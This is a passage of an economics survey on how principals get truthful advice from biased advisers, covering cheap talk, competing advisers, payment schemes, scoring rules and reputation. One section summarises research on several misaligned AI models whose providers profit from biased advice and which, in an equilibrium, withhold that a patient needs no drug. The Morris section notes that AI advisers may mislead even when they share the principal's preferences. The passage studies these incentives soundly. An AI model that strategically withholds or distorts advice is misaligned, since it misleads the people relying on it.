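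In their model, actions lie along a line, and the outcome follows a random path, called a Brownian motion, that falls on average as the action increases. The adviser knows the whole path, while the principal knows only where it starts, how fast it falls on average (the drift) and how variable it is. The principal wants an outcome of 0, and the adviser wants b, which is between 0 and the starting point.

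Suppose the adviser recommends the first action that produces b. Every smaller action has a worse outcome for the principal. A larger action might be better, but it is a gamble. If the principal goes x beyond the recommendation, its expected squared loss is

(b − dx)² + vx,

where d is the average fall per unit of action and v is the variance added per unit. Accepting the recommendation costs b². Going further never pays if b is at most v/(2d).

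For example, let d be 1, v be 0.25 and b be 0.1. If the principal accepts the recommendation, its expected loss is 0.01. Going 0.1 further makes the average outcome 0, but the added variance creates an expected loss of 0.025. The principal therefore accepts advice it knows is biased, and the adviser gets the outcome it would have chosen with full authority. The principal's loss is b², as it is under delegation, but here it keeps the right to decide.

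With a larger bias, this simple strategy fails because the principal would rather take the gamble. Aybas and Callander show that in some environments an adviser with a large bias can still get its preferred outcome by choosing a recommendation that also makes the other actions look less attractive. The advice is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for both parties, but the principal bears the entire loss from the bias.

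### Making disagreement costly

A second adviser lets the principal check the first. Suppose both know the state and report at the same time. If some decision were bad for both advisers in every state, the principal could take that decision whenever their reports differed. An adviser who expected the other to tell the truth would then tell the truth too.

The principal cannot commit to this threat, so the threat works only if the principal believes, after a disagreement, that the harmful decision is the right one. The definition of equilibrium allows this belief because it barely restricts what the principal may believe after a pair of reports that should never occur.

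Suppose the state is between 0 and 1, and one adviser wants a decision 0.2 above the principal's while the other wants one 0.2 below it. The first reports 0.6 and the second reports 0.5. If the state is 0.5, the first adviser lied, and it gains if the decision is between 0.5 and 0.9. If the state is 0.6, the second lied, and it gains if the decision is between 0.2 and 0.6. To deter both lies, the principal must choose a decision of at most 0.2 or at least 0.9. The principal must therefore conclude from two similar reports near the middle that the state is probably far from both.

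Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that if the advisers have opposite biases, full revelation is possible on this scale exactly when the sizes of the two biases add up to at most 1/2. If both advisers want a higher decision than the principal does, full revelation is always possible. The principal acts on the lower report, so neither adviser can raise the decision alone. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan pointed out this equilibrium and proved that full revelation is impossible if the advisers report one after the other. Battaglini adds that two advisers who can talk beforehand could agree to exaggerate together, since neither would lose by it.

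Such threats also work only if advisers never make mistakes. Battaglini supposes that each adviser has a small chance of observing a random state instead of the true one. If the advisers report 0.5 and 0.6, the principal will then conclude that one report is correct and the other is a mistake, and has no reason to choose an extreme decision. An adviser can therefore gain by slightly distorting its report. With one issue, no equilibrium in which both advisers report the state truthfully is robust to such mistakes. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium is robust to them.

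### Asking each adviser a different question

With two issues, the principal can learn the state without comparing the advisers' reports. Suppose adviser 1 wants the decision on the first issue to be 3 higher than the principal does, but agrees with the principal on the second. Adviser 2 agrees with the principal on the first issue, but wants the decision on the second to be 3 higher than the principal does. The principal can then ask adviser 2 about the first issue and adviser 1 about the second, and ignore anything else they say.

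If both advisers tell the truth, each has a squared loss of 9. Adviser 1 can change only the decision on the second issue, where it wants what the principal wants, so a misreport of size d would raise its loss to 9 + d². Adviser 1 therefore does best by telling the truth, however large its bias on the first issue.

The published version of Battaglini's paper (2002) shows that with several advisers and more than one dimension, full revelation is generically possible even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large. The two biases must point along different lines, but they don't have to line up with the issues. The principal asks each adviser a question whose answer moves the decision at right angles to that adviser's bias.

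For example, suppose adviser 1 wants only the first number higher, while adviser 2 wants both numbers higher by the same amount. The principal asks adviser 1 for the sum of the two numbers and adviser 2 for the first number, then subtracts to find the second. If adviser 1 lies, only the principal's estimate of the second number changes. If adviser 2 lies, one estimate rises and the other falls by the same amount. Neither lie brings the decision closer to what the lying adviser wants.

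In the simpler example, both advisers would do better if they agreed to exaggerate. If each overstated its number by 1, each would lose 5 instead of 9. But if only one exaggerated, it would lose 10 and the other would lose only 4. Each therefore prefers to tell the truth whatever the other does. Battaglini proves that, with squared-error losses, truth-telling is the only equilibrium of the advisers' reporting game. An agreement to exaggerate would need outside enforcement, such as the prospect of future dealings.

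The construction also passes the test in which advisers occasionally make mistakes, because any pair of answers describes a possible state. The advisers don't need to know each other's preferred outcomes, but the principal must know the direction of each bias.

Battaglini's motivating example is the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. The car industry argued about jobs and environmentalists about health, and the House learned a good deal from both. The example fits the idea that opposed advisers will speak on different issues, but it fits Battaglini's construction less well. Each lobby seems to have spoken about the issue it cared most about, whereas in the construction each adviser answers only a question on which it has nothing to gain by lying.

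### When some answers cannot both be true

Battaglini's construction allows the state to be any pair of numbers. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) examines cases where some pairs are impossible. For example, suppose a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker would ask the right-wing analyst how much education needs and the left-wing analyst how much the military needs. But if one of them lies, the two amounts may add up to more than the budget. The policymaker then knows someone has lied and must decide what to do.

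This makes a threat necessary again. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation is possible exactly when, for every pair of conflicting reports, there is a feasible decision that would not reward either adviser for having lied. Such a decision always exists if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance between two states. For very large biases, it exists only if some feasible decision is as bad as possible for both advisers. In the budget example, the policymaker could respond to impossible demands by spending everything on healthcare.

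Such a response may not be believable. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also require that when two reports are almost the same, the principal's beliefs stay close to them. If there are two issues and the set of possible states has a smooth boundary, this requirement rules out full revelation however small the biases are, unless they point in exactly the same direction. Under mild conditions, and as long as the biases are not exactly opposed, the best equilibrium that meets the requirement still conveys at least some fixed amount of information however large the biases become.

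Noise in what the advisers observe may also be a problem. If the issues are related and neither report is exact, a principal may use an answer about one issue to revise its estimate of the other. An adviser's answer could then move the decision in a direction in which the adviser is biased. Under different assumptions, Battaglini found in 2004 that full revelation with unbounded states survives noisy observation, while Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin found in 2007 that it does not.

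### Two advisers in the laboratory

In *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2011) tested a simple version of Battaglini's construction with 260 students in Taiwan. The state had two dimensions, left or right and up or down, and the four combinations were equally likely. Each adviser shared the principal's interest on one dimension if the report on the other was truthful. The students played 50 rounds with changing partners.

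Over the last 30 rounds, principals with two advisers chose the action that matched the state 73 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for principals with one. In the last two rounds, the figures were 85 and 49 per cent. Theory predicts 100 and 50 per cent. The first adviser reported left or right correctly 89 per cent of the time, and the second reported up or down correctly 94 per cent of the time. Each adviser's messages about the other dimension were close to random. When the advisers contradicted each other, most principals followed each one on the dimension where it was reliable.

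Lai and colleagues then limited each adviser to reporting on its own dimension and compared a game with four states to one with three, which left out the combination of right and down. In the three-state game, the advisers' messages could together describe a state that didn't exist, as in the budget example. When they did, the equilibrium requires the principal to choose left and up, the action furthest from the reported state, at least half the time. No principal did this in the last 30 rounds. They almost always chose one of the two actions that would have been right if only one adviser had lied.

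Truthful messages led to the correct action in 60 per cent of these rounds, compared with 80 per cent in the game with all four states. Even the 60 per cent seems partly due to honesty, since 19 of the 44 advisers in the smaller game nearly always told the truth when they would have gained by lying. The experiment therefore supports Battaglini's division of questions in a simple setting where everyone knows the biases, but gives little support to equilibria that rely on implausible threats.

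In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) removed both advantages. Their two advisers reported on one number with many possible values, and the principal didn't know either adviser's bias. The advisers consistently exaggerated, though at first their messages revealed more than equilibrium predicts. Exaggeration grew over time, and communication broke down despite the presence of a second adviser. The advisers seemed to know they had to exaggerate, but they responded too little to their own information and to their opponents' past behavior.

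### Competing AI models

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a user can get the benefits of an aligned AI from several misaligned ones. The user, Alice, must choose an action a, whose value depends on an unknown state y. She has some relevant information and the AI models have more. Each AI's provider has its own utility function, which also depends on a and y.

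Unlike in cheap talk, each provider in their model first commits to a rule for how its AI will converse. This commitment represents fixing a model's weights and releasing it. Alice sees all the rules, talks to the AIs and then acts. The model extends Bayesian persuasion, in which an adviser commits to a reporting rule before it learns the state.

The main assumption is that some weighted average of the AIs' utilities is close to Alice's. In symbols, there must be weights wᵢ that are non-negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

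|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state, where Uᵢ is the utility of AI i and u is Alice's. Her utility then lies within ε of the convex hull of the AIs' utilities, meaning the set of all their weighted averages, apart from the constant. No single AI has to be close to her, and she doesn't have to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI's utility is higher when the patient does well, but also when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two AIs with different sponsors, and each one's utility is the doctor's utility plus a bonus s if she prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of their utilities is then the doctor's utility plus s/2, whichever of the two drugs she prescribes. The constant c cancels the s/2, so ε is zero.

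By the first theorem, Alice's payoff in every equilibrium is at most 2ε below what she would get with a perfectly aligned AI, provided that an aligned AI could lead her to her best action given everyone's information. To prove this, suppose one provider switched to the rule that an aligned AI would use. Alice could listen to that provider's AI alone, so she would do at least as well as with an aligned AI. The result would be the same whichever provider switched, and no provider gains by switching in equilibrium, so the switch cannot raise the weighted average of their utilities. Apart from the constant, that average is within ε of Alice's utility both before and after the switch. Her equilibrium payoff is therefore at most 2ε below what the switch would give her.

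Two further results relax the conditions. If Alice reports her beliefs truthfully and chooses better actions with higher probability instead of always choosing the best one, an aligned AI only needs to be able to teach her roughly how valuable each action is. If she tests all the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best, the guarantee holds without extra assumptions about how information is distributed.

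The experiments mainly test the assumption about averages. In one, a language model with a hand-written prompt rated 1,000 ethical scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, and its ratings stood in for a person's. Collina and colleagues had a language model rephrase the prompt in 100 ways to create imperfect copies. In the other, they compared ratings from 100 prompts with average human ratings of films from the MovieLens dataset. In both, the best weighted average was substantially closer to the target ratings than the best single AI was. Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria in a simplified version of the game in which Alice picks one AI. She always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better.

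The film experiment is stronger evidence for the assumption than the ethics experiment. In the ethics experiment, a language model supplied both the target and the ratings, so the experiment could not detect an error that all language models share relative to people.

Shared errors matter because averaging doesn't remove them. Collina and colleagues argue that if many developers try to match the user's utility and err at random, the average of their models will be close to that utility. With 100 models and independent errors, the typical error of a simple average is a tenth of a single model's. If the errors of each pair of models have a correlation of 0.3, the average's typical error is 55 per cent of a single model's, and adding more models hardly reduces it. Models trained on similar data, or by companies that all profit from longer use, could easily have correlated errors.

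To see how a shared bias affects the guarantee, suppose the doctor in the drug example can also prescribe nothing. Both companies prefer some prescription to none, and the average of their utilities is now biased towards each drug over no drug by s/2. With the best constant, ε is s/4, so the theorem guarantees only that the doctor loses no more than s/2.

She can lose almost that much. Suppose that a few patients need no drug, that prescribing one anyway lowers the payoffs of the doctor and both companies by g each, and that without further information she prescribes each company's drug half the time. Each company then expects s/2 − g from such a patient if neither AI reveals that no drug is needed, and nothing if one of them does. If g is below s/2, there is an equilibrium in which neither AI reveals that these patients need no drug. Competition still gives each AI a reason to reveal when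 its rival's drug is the wrong choice, but not to reveal that a patient needs no drug.

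## Paying an adviser for good results or penalising lies

When competition between advisers fails, a principal can try to change a single adviser's incentives by paying for good results, penalising false statements or rewarding accurate forecasts.

### Pay that depends on the result

Suppose that the adviser has its usual loss, (a − ω − b)², and also loses k(a − ω)², so that it bears part of the principal's error. Its total loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to a is zero:

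2(a − ω − b) + 2k(a − ω) = 0, so a = ω + b/(1 + k).

The adviser now wants a decision b/(1 + k) above the principal's. This is its effective bias, the bias that remains once the reward is added to its own preferences. The total loss can also be written as

(1 + k)(a − ω − b/(1 + k))² + kb²/(1 + k).

The last term doesn't depend on the decision, and the factor 1 + k doesn't change which decisions the adviser prefers. The adviser therefore behaves exactly like a Crawford–Sobel adviser with bias b/(1 + k), so the earlier interval formula applies.

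With b = 0.12 and no such pay, the adviser can distinguish two intervals, and the principal's expected loss is 0.0352. Setting k = 2 lowers the effective bias to 0.04, which allows four intervals and a loss of 0.0132. Setting k = 11 lowers it to 0.01, which allows seven intervals and a loss of 0.0033. No finite k brings the effective bias to zero, so the principal never learns the state exactly if the state can be any number from 0 to 1. In the four-state example, however, k = 1/2 lowers the bias from 3/16 to 1/8, which is enough for the adviser to be able to report every state truthfully.

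The reward must be large compared with what the adviser has at stake to reduce the bias much. If the adviser's own loss is s(a − ω − b)², the effective bias is sb/(s + k). With s = 10 and b = 0.12, a reward of k = 2 lowers the bias only to 0.1, which still allows just two intervals. Without the reward, a salesperson who cares only about a commission of c per unit of a has no reason to reveal anything. With the reward, the salesperson wants a = ω + c/(2k), and some communication is possible if k is more than twice c.

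To pay in this way, the principal must observe how large its loss was, but not the state itself. If the principal collects the penalty and both parties' losses are in money, the principal's loss becomes (1 − k)(a − ω)². When k is above 1, the principal gains more from the penalty than it loses from a bad decision, so it would want to decide badly. A principal who shares its results with the adviser must therefore keep k below 1, which can at most halve the bias. A larger k needs an outside payer or a reward that nobody has to fund, such as the score a developer gives a model in training.

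### Paying for the advice itself

Results may be hard to verify in court. *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) therefore studies contracts in which the fee depends only on what the adviser reports. The principal commits to the fees, which cannot be negative, but remains free to make any decision.

Such a contract can get the adviser to reveal the state fully. In the uniform-quadratic case, the cheapest contract that does this pays the adviser 2b(1 − m) for a report of m. If the principal believes the report, an adviser who overstates the state by d gains 2bd − d² from the higher decision but loses 2bd in fees, so it is worse off by d². The fee falls as the report rises, by exactly enough to offset the bias. Because the fee depends only on the report, no one has to check the state.

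However, the average fee for full revelation is b. At b = 0.12, the principal would pay 0.12 on average to avoid a loss of 0.0833, the loss with no adviser. Krishna and Morgan show that in the uniform-quadratic case, buying full revelation is always worse for the principal than offering no contract. In their more general model, it is never the best contract. Getting the truth in the highest states costs little in those states, but it raises the fee the principal must pay in every lower state.

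Under the best contract, the principal pays for exact reports only in the lowest states, never more than a quarter of all states, and pays nothing for vague reports. At b = 0.12, the adviser reports the exact state when it is below 0.19, for a fee that falls from 0.059 to 0.013 as the state rises. Above 0.19, the adviser says only whether the state is above or below 0.36. The principal's average loss from fees and errors combined is 0.0295, compared with 0.0352 without a contract.

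If the principal lets the adviser decide, it loses only b², or 0.0144 when b = 0.12. Krishna and Morgan find that paying for advice beats full delegation only when b is above 0.244. If the principal can also commit to its decisions, the best contract combines fees with limited delegation, and the principal loses 0.0118 at the same b = 0.12. It loses only slightly more, 0.0121, if it pays nothing and lets the adviser choose any number up to 1 − b.

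These results depend heavily on the rule against negative fees. If the adviser could pay b for the post before learning the state, it would get b back in fees on average, so the principal would learn the exact state at no net cost. The adviser would gain too. At b = 0.12, its expected loss would fall from 0.0496 to 0.0144. But this works only if the adviser has money and values it, and the principal knows the bias. If the principal sets the fees for a bias of 0.12 and the true bias is 0.2, an effective bias of 0.08 remains.

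### Shares in the enterprise

Antić and Persico, in *Cheap Talk with Endogenous Conflict of Interest*, study conflicts that come from the parties' shareholdings, which they can change before the adviser learns the state. In one of their examples, an investor with θ shares in a venture has the payoff

θaω − r(θa)²/2,

where a is the capital the venture invests, ω is the average return and r is the investor's dislike of risk. The investor's preferred a is ω/(rθ). Someone with more shares bears more of the risk and so wants the venture to invest less. Two investors who dislike risk equally agree on the strategy only if they hold equal numbers of shares.

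Suppose one investor advises another, who controls the venture, and both can buy and sell shares in a competitive market beforehand. Antić and Persico prove that there is an equilibrium in which the two investors' preferences match exactly. If all states are equally likely, the adviser can then fully reveal what it knows.

The result can fail if the controlling investor cannot trade. Suppose that a founder keeps a quarter of the shares and that everyone dislikes risk equally. For the result to hold, the adviser would also need a quarter, but if there are at least three other investors, it doesn't own that many in any equilibrium. The others would benefit from the better decisions that its purchase makes possible, but the share price doesn't compensate the adviser for this, so it buys too few shares.

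A principal can also pay the adviser partly in shares. If communication were the only concern, the principal would give the adviser just enough shares to align their preferences. But shares also motivate effort. When the adviser's effort raises output, the principal gives it at least that many shares and may give it more. An adviser with more shares than alignment requires wants a more cautious strategy than the principal does, so it has a reason to misreport.

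Antić and Persico reach a more favourable result than Krishna and Morgan partly because their principal can lower the adviser's fixed salary to recover the value of the shares. The conflict in their model also comes from shareholdings, so changing those holdings can remove it completely. An adviser that earns a commission from another company would keep that interest however many shares it held. The principal must be able to see what the adviser owns. If the parties acquire shares secretly, neither can use a purchase to make communication more credible, so both have less reason to align their holdings.

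### A penalty on false statements

Paying for good results changes which decision the adviser wants, while a penalty for lying reduces the adviser's payoff more for some reports than for others. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies an adviser who loses k(m − ω)² for reporting m when the state is ω. The model sets no upper limit on the state or the report.

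Suppose first that there is no lower limit either. In one equilibrium, the adviser always reports ω + b/k, and the principal subtracts b/k and learns the state exactly. If the adviser usually exaggerates by c and raises one report by a further small amount d, the decision moves d closer to the one the adviser wants. This reduces the adviser's loss by about 2bd, but the larger lie adds about 2kcd to the penalty. The two effects cancel when c = b/k, so the adviser has no reason to exaggerate more or less.

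For example, if b = 0.12 and k = 2, the adviser exaggerates by 0.06. Its total loss is 0.0216, of which 0.0144 comes from the decision being lower than it wants and 0.0072 from the penalty for lying. If it told the truth, the principal would still subtract 0.06, so the decision would be 0.18 lower than the adviser wants and its loss would be 0.0324. The adviser therefore lies every time, even though the lie is penalised and the principal corrects for it.

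The advice is fully informative because each state leads to a different report. The exaggeration is stable, unlike under cheap talk, because a larger lie is penalised more. In this equilibrium, a smaller penalty makes the reports less truthful but no less informative. With k = 0.01, the adviser would exaggerate by 12.

If the state has a lower limit of 0, the exaggeration is zero there and approaches b/k as the state rises. An adviser who sees 0 has no reason to incur a penalty for lying, because nobody can mistake it for an adviser who saw a lower state.

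A principal who takes the reports at face value makes an error of b/k. Credulous listeners can also have the same effect as a lying cost, as the naive principals did in Ottaviani's model. Kartik and colleagues also consider an analyst who addresses a whole market and cares only about its average response. If a quarter of investors are naive and b = 0.12, the naive investors' responses are 0.48 too high and the others' are exactly right, so the average is 0.12 too high, as the analyst wants. Kartik and colleagues see this as a reason for regulators to separate research from investment banking, which would protect naive investors without harming the others.

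### When reports have a ceiling

If the state and the report must both be between 0 and 1, an adviser who sees 0.97 cannot exaggerate by reporting 1.03. Kartik shows that full revelation then fails for any finite penalty, at least when higher states never lead to lower reports. In the equilibria he focuses on, the adviser reveals low states through exaggerated reports and claims the maximum in all the highest states.

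In the uniform-quadratic case with b = 0.12 and k = 2, the adviser reports 1 in every state above 0.91, and the principal chooses about 0.955. Below 0.91, the principal learns the state exactly. The table compares this penalty with pay for results at the same k. The principal's losses exclude any payments between the parties.

| k | Effective bias with pay for results | Principal's loss with pay for results | States revealed exactly with a lying penalty | Principal's loss with a lying penalty |
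|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.0352 | None | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 | 0.096 | 0.0300 | Below 0.56 | 0.0070 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0132 | Below 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.0033 | Below 0.98 | Less than 0.000001 |

The lying penalty does much better because the same report draws a smaller penalty in a higher state. An adviser who sees 0.5 is penalised less for reporting 0.56 than one who sees 0.4, so the report helps the principal tell the two states apart. Paying for results puts no penalty on the report itself, so the adviser can still shade it whenever it would gain from doing so.

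The penalty also benefits the adviser. At k = 2, its expected loss is about 0.021, including the penalty, compared with 0.0496 under cheap talk. The penalty can also make delegation the worse choice for the principal. Kartik calculates that when k is at least 1/4, the principal does better by keeping the decision than by delegating it without limits, whatever the bias.

When the penalty for lying is very small, the adviser may make the same formal claim in every state and convey information in other ways. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, gives the example of a sales agent who forecasts demand for a manager, who then sets the agent's quota. Falsifying the written forecast takes work, but making a remark while handing it over does not. If that work is small enough, there is generally an equilibrium in which the agent submits the same extreme forecast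 whatever demand they expect, and the remark reveals an interval containing the demand they expect, as in the Crawford–Sobel model. The manager can therefore still learn something when the written forecasts are identical.

An adviser may be able to avoid a penalty for lying by making a vague but true statement, depending on how the principal interprets it. Kartik considers an adviser who always wants the principal to think the state is higher. In one equilibrium, the principal assumes the state is at the lowest point of any range the adviser reports, so "somewhere from 0.3 to 1" has the same effect as "0.3" and the adviser gains nothing by being vague. If the principal instead assumes a higher point in the range, the adviser can benefit from a vague statement without being penalised for lying.

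Someone must also check the adviser's reports. In *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022), the principal can pay to find out whether a claim is true. In the equilibrium that is best for the principal, an adviser who sees one of the highest states reports it precisely and truthfully. An adviser who sees one of the lowest states falsely claims to have seen one of the highest, and the principal checks claims of high states at random. If nobody lied, the principal would have no reason to pay for checks, and if it never checked, the adviser would have no reason to tell the truth. Costly checks can therefore limit this kind of lying but not eliminate it.

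### Rewards for accurate forecasts

Sometimes the state is a probability, such as a patient's chance of recovery. Nobody can observe a probability afterwards, but a scoring rule can reward a forecast based only on what happened. A rule is proper if an adviser with no other interest gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

The quadratic rule is a standard example. An adviser who forecasts that the patient will recover with probability q has a penalty of (1 − q)² if the patient recovers and q² if not. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

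p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The adviser can change only the first term, which is zero when q = p. If the chance of recovery is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest forecast and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9.

The first term has the same form as Kartik's lying cost. On average, the rule penalises a false probability just as if someone had observed the true one. An adviser that also earns c for each unit by which it raises the forecast will still exaggerate. If the penalty is k times the quadratic score, it reports p + c/(2k). As with the other remedies, the penalty must be large compared with the adviser's stake to keep the exaggeration small.

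The rule can fail even without such a stake if the forecast affects what the principal does. Suppose treatment A would cure a patient with probability 0.6 and treatment B with probability 0.1. The doctor asks an adviser for both probabilities and uses the treatment with the higher forecast. The doctor then scores only that forecast, because nobody sees what the other treatment would have done.

If the adviser is honest, the doctor uses A and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the adviser instead reports that A has no chance of success and correctly reports B's chance as 0.1, the doctor uses B and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The adviser does better by recommending a treatment that has a 90% chance of failing, because its outcome is easier to predict. The false forecast about A goes unpenalised because the doctor never tries A.

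The doctor could repair the rule by using the treatment with the lower forecast one time in 100. If she multiplies the penalty by 100 on those occasions and divides it by 0.99 on the others, both forecasts count in full on average. Which treatment the adviser favours then no longer affects its expected score, so it does best by being honest about both, but one patient in 100 gets the treatment that looks worse.

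*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) models an adviser that recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and a principal that always follows the recommendation. The paper shows that a payment rule can give the adviser a strict incentive to recommend the best action and to reveal how much the principal should expect to gain from it. A rule that also gives a strict incentive to reveal anything else about the possible outcomes will sometimes make a worse recommendation more profitable for the adviser.

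The rules that work give or sell the adviser shares in the principal's success. For example, suppose that a cure is worth 1 and a failure 0, and that the adviser predicts an average value of v for the treatment it recommends. The doctor pays it v times the actual value, minus v²/2. This is like letting the adviser buy v shares at a price that rises steadily from 0 to v. An adviser who expects an average value of u earns

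vu − v²/2

on average, which is highest when v = u and then equals u²/2. Treatment A would earn it 0.18 and treatment B only 0.005, so it recommends A and predicts 0.6. Unlike the quadratic rule, this one never pays more for a worse treatment that is easier to predict.

Such a rule gives the adviser an interest in the principal's success, but a larger interest can still outweigh it. Suppose the adviser receives a share θ of the value of a cure, while B's maker pays it s for each recommendation. The adviser recommends B whenever A's chance of success exceeds B's by less than s/θ. If the share is 0.1 and the maker pays 0.02, the adviser recommends A only if A's chance of success is at least 0.2 higher than B's. A larger share reduces the harm the commission can do, but when the two treatments are almost equally good, even a small commission determines which one the adviser recommends.

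## An adviser whose bias is unknown and who will be asked again

Most of these payment schemes work only if the principal knows the adviser's bias, and often the principal doesn't. A patient may not know whether her doctor has a stake in the drug he recommends. But if the principal will need advice again and can find out whether past advice was true, it can stop listening to an adviser who misled it. The adviser may then tell the truth to keep its influence over later decisions.

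### Friends and enemies

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied an adviser who is either a friend or an enemy of the principal. A friend wants what the principal wants and tells the truth. An enemy wants the opposite, but loses its influence if the principal discovers a lie. So an enemy tells the truth for a while to pass for a friend, then lies when a decision is important enough.

A two-period example shows how much a true report raises the principal's trust. In each period the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser sees it. The principal wants to minimise its squared error, so its decision is the probability it assigns to state 1. The enemy's payoff is the distance between the decision and the state, multiplied by the decision's importance, which is 3 in the first period and 5 in the second. The principal learns the state after each decision. At the start,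 it assigns probability 0.6 to the adviser being a friend.

In the second period, the enemy has no reason to protect its reputation. If the principal's trust p is at least 1/2, the enemy lies and gets 5p. If trust has fallen to zero, the principal ignores the adviser and chooses 1/2, so the enemy gets only 2.5.

Suppose that in the first period the enemy tells the truth with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the principal's trust after a true report is

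0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4q).

In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth with probability q = 3/8, so reports are true 75 per cent of the time. A true report raises trust from 0.6 to 0.8, and a lie reduces it to zero because a friend never lies. An enemy who lies gets 3 × 0.75 now and 2.5 later, while one who tells the truth gets 3 × 0.25 now and 5 × 0.8 later. Both add up to 4.75, so the enemy is willing to do either.

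The principal gains from asking the same adviser twice. Its expected squared errors, weighted by importance, add up to 1.475, compared with 1.92 if it consulted a new adviser each time, with the same chance of finding a friend, and 2 with no advice. Some of the gain comes from the enemy's occasional honesty in the first period, and the rest from the principal knowing more about the adviser in the second.

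If the second decision still has an importance of 5, an enemy always tells the truth in the first period when the first decision's importance is 0.5 or less, and always lies when it is 12.5 or more. A true report on a small enough matter therefore gives no reason to trust the adviser more, because an enemy would also tell the truth, so q is 1 and the formula gives 0.6 again. A true report proves that the adviser is not an enemy only if every enemy would have lied.

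Sobel presents the theory as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. Under such an arrangement, an enemy has a reason to behave well only while enough of the relationship remains, and the enemy can choose when to betray the principal.

### Lies that pass for mistakes

In Sobel's model, one lie exposes an enemy because the adviser knows the state exactly. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the model to advisers whose own information is sometimes wrong, such as insiders and market gurus who can mislead investors and trade against them.

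Suppose the adviser's information is right 75 per cent of the time, and an enemy again passes it on honestly three times in eight. A correct report now raises trust from 0.6 to 0.72, and an incorrect one lowers it only to 0.4. An enemy whose lie turns out to be incorrect loses no more trust than a friend who makes an honest mistake. It keeps two-thirds of its credibility, and can rebuild the rest and lie again.

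Bénabou and Laroque found that such advisers can manipulate the market repeatedly without investors fully finding them out. They concluded that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary when truthfulness is hard to verify. These restrictions reduce what an adviser can gain by lying, so they don't depend on investors detecting lies.

### When the truth looks like bias

Sobel, like Bénabou and Laroque, assumed that a friend tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that a friend may also lie so that the principal will listen in future. His example is a social scientist who advises a policymaker on affirmative action. She is not racist, but she has concluded that the policy is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other issues. She may therefore recommend the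 policy anyway.

Morris's model also has two periods, two equally likely states and an adviser whose information is right with probability γ. But his bad adviser always wants a higher decision, whatever the state, so it reports 1 more often than a good adviser does. A report of 1 therefore lowers the adviser's reputation even when it is correct. Let λ be the probability that the adviser is good, and suppose that a good adviser reports honestly and a bad one always reports 1. After a report of 1 that turns out to be right, the principal's trust is

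λγ / (λγ + 1 − λ).

If λ is 0.6 and γ is 0.75, a report of 1 that turns out to be right lowers the principal's trust from 0.6 to 0.53, even though the adviser may have been honest. If the report turns out to be wrong, trust falls to 0.27. A report of 0 raises trust to 1 even if it is wrong, because only a good adviser makes it.

A good adviser who sees evidence for state 1 must therefore choose between a better decision now and more influence later. With these numbers, honesty stops being an equilibrium when the second decision is more than about 15 times as important to the principal as the first. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the adviser conveys no information in the first period.

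Communication breaks down completely because the more often a good adviser reports 0 against its evidence, the less the principal infers from a 0, and the less one more false report harms the decision. A bad adviser also gains less from reporting 1, because doing so damages its reputation more. Eventually both kinds of adviser would behave alike, and the principal would have no reason to listen.

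In the example, the principal's expected squared error on the first decision then rises from 0.223 to 0.25, the same as with no advice. The principal also learns nothing about the adviser. It would do better if it could promise not to hold the first report against the adviser, or if someone else who could not see the record made the second decision.

Concern for reputation can still help the principal when the current decision matters enough for good advisers to stay honest. Bad advisers may then lie less often, and the principal learns whether its adviser is good or bad. But a longer relationship doesn't guarantee this. Morris gives an example where the interaction repeats forever and no informative equilibrium exists, even though the good adviser is extremely patient and the bad one extremely impatient.

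The breakdown also requires that everyone knows which way a bad adviser is biased. If bad advisers want the opposite of what the principal wants, as in Sobel's model, telling the truth never makes a good adviser look like a bad one. The prospect of future influence can also keep both kinds of adviser honest if the adviser has perfect information or can later prove what it saw.

Morris adds that a good adviser who likes telling the truth for its own sake would find it easier to stand out from a bad one. For AI advisers, this means that sharing the principal's preferences about decisions doesn't guarantee honest advice. The social scientist misleads the policymaker because she wants exactly what he wants. If she also valued honesty for its own sake, she would have a reason to tell him the truth even when he might not believe it.

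Pavesi and Scotti (2017), in *Good Lies*, find that an expert whose skill and integrity are both in doubt may report truthfully if it cares enough about seeming skilled and unbiased. But the principal then learns only about the expert's skill. The principal can also learn about its bias only in an equilibrium with some misreporting, so honest advice now can lead to a worse choice of adviser later.

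### Endless messages from an unknown adviser

In the models so far, the principal learns the state after each decision. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, remove this feedback and let the adviser send an infinite series of messages about a single state before anyone acts.

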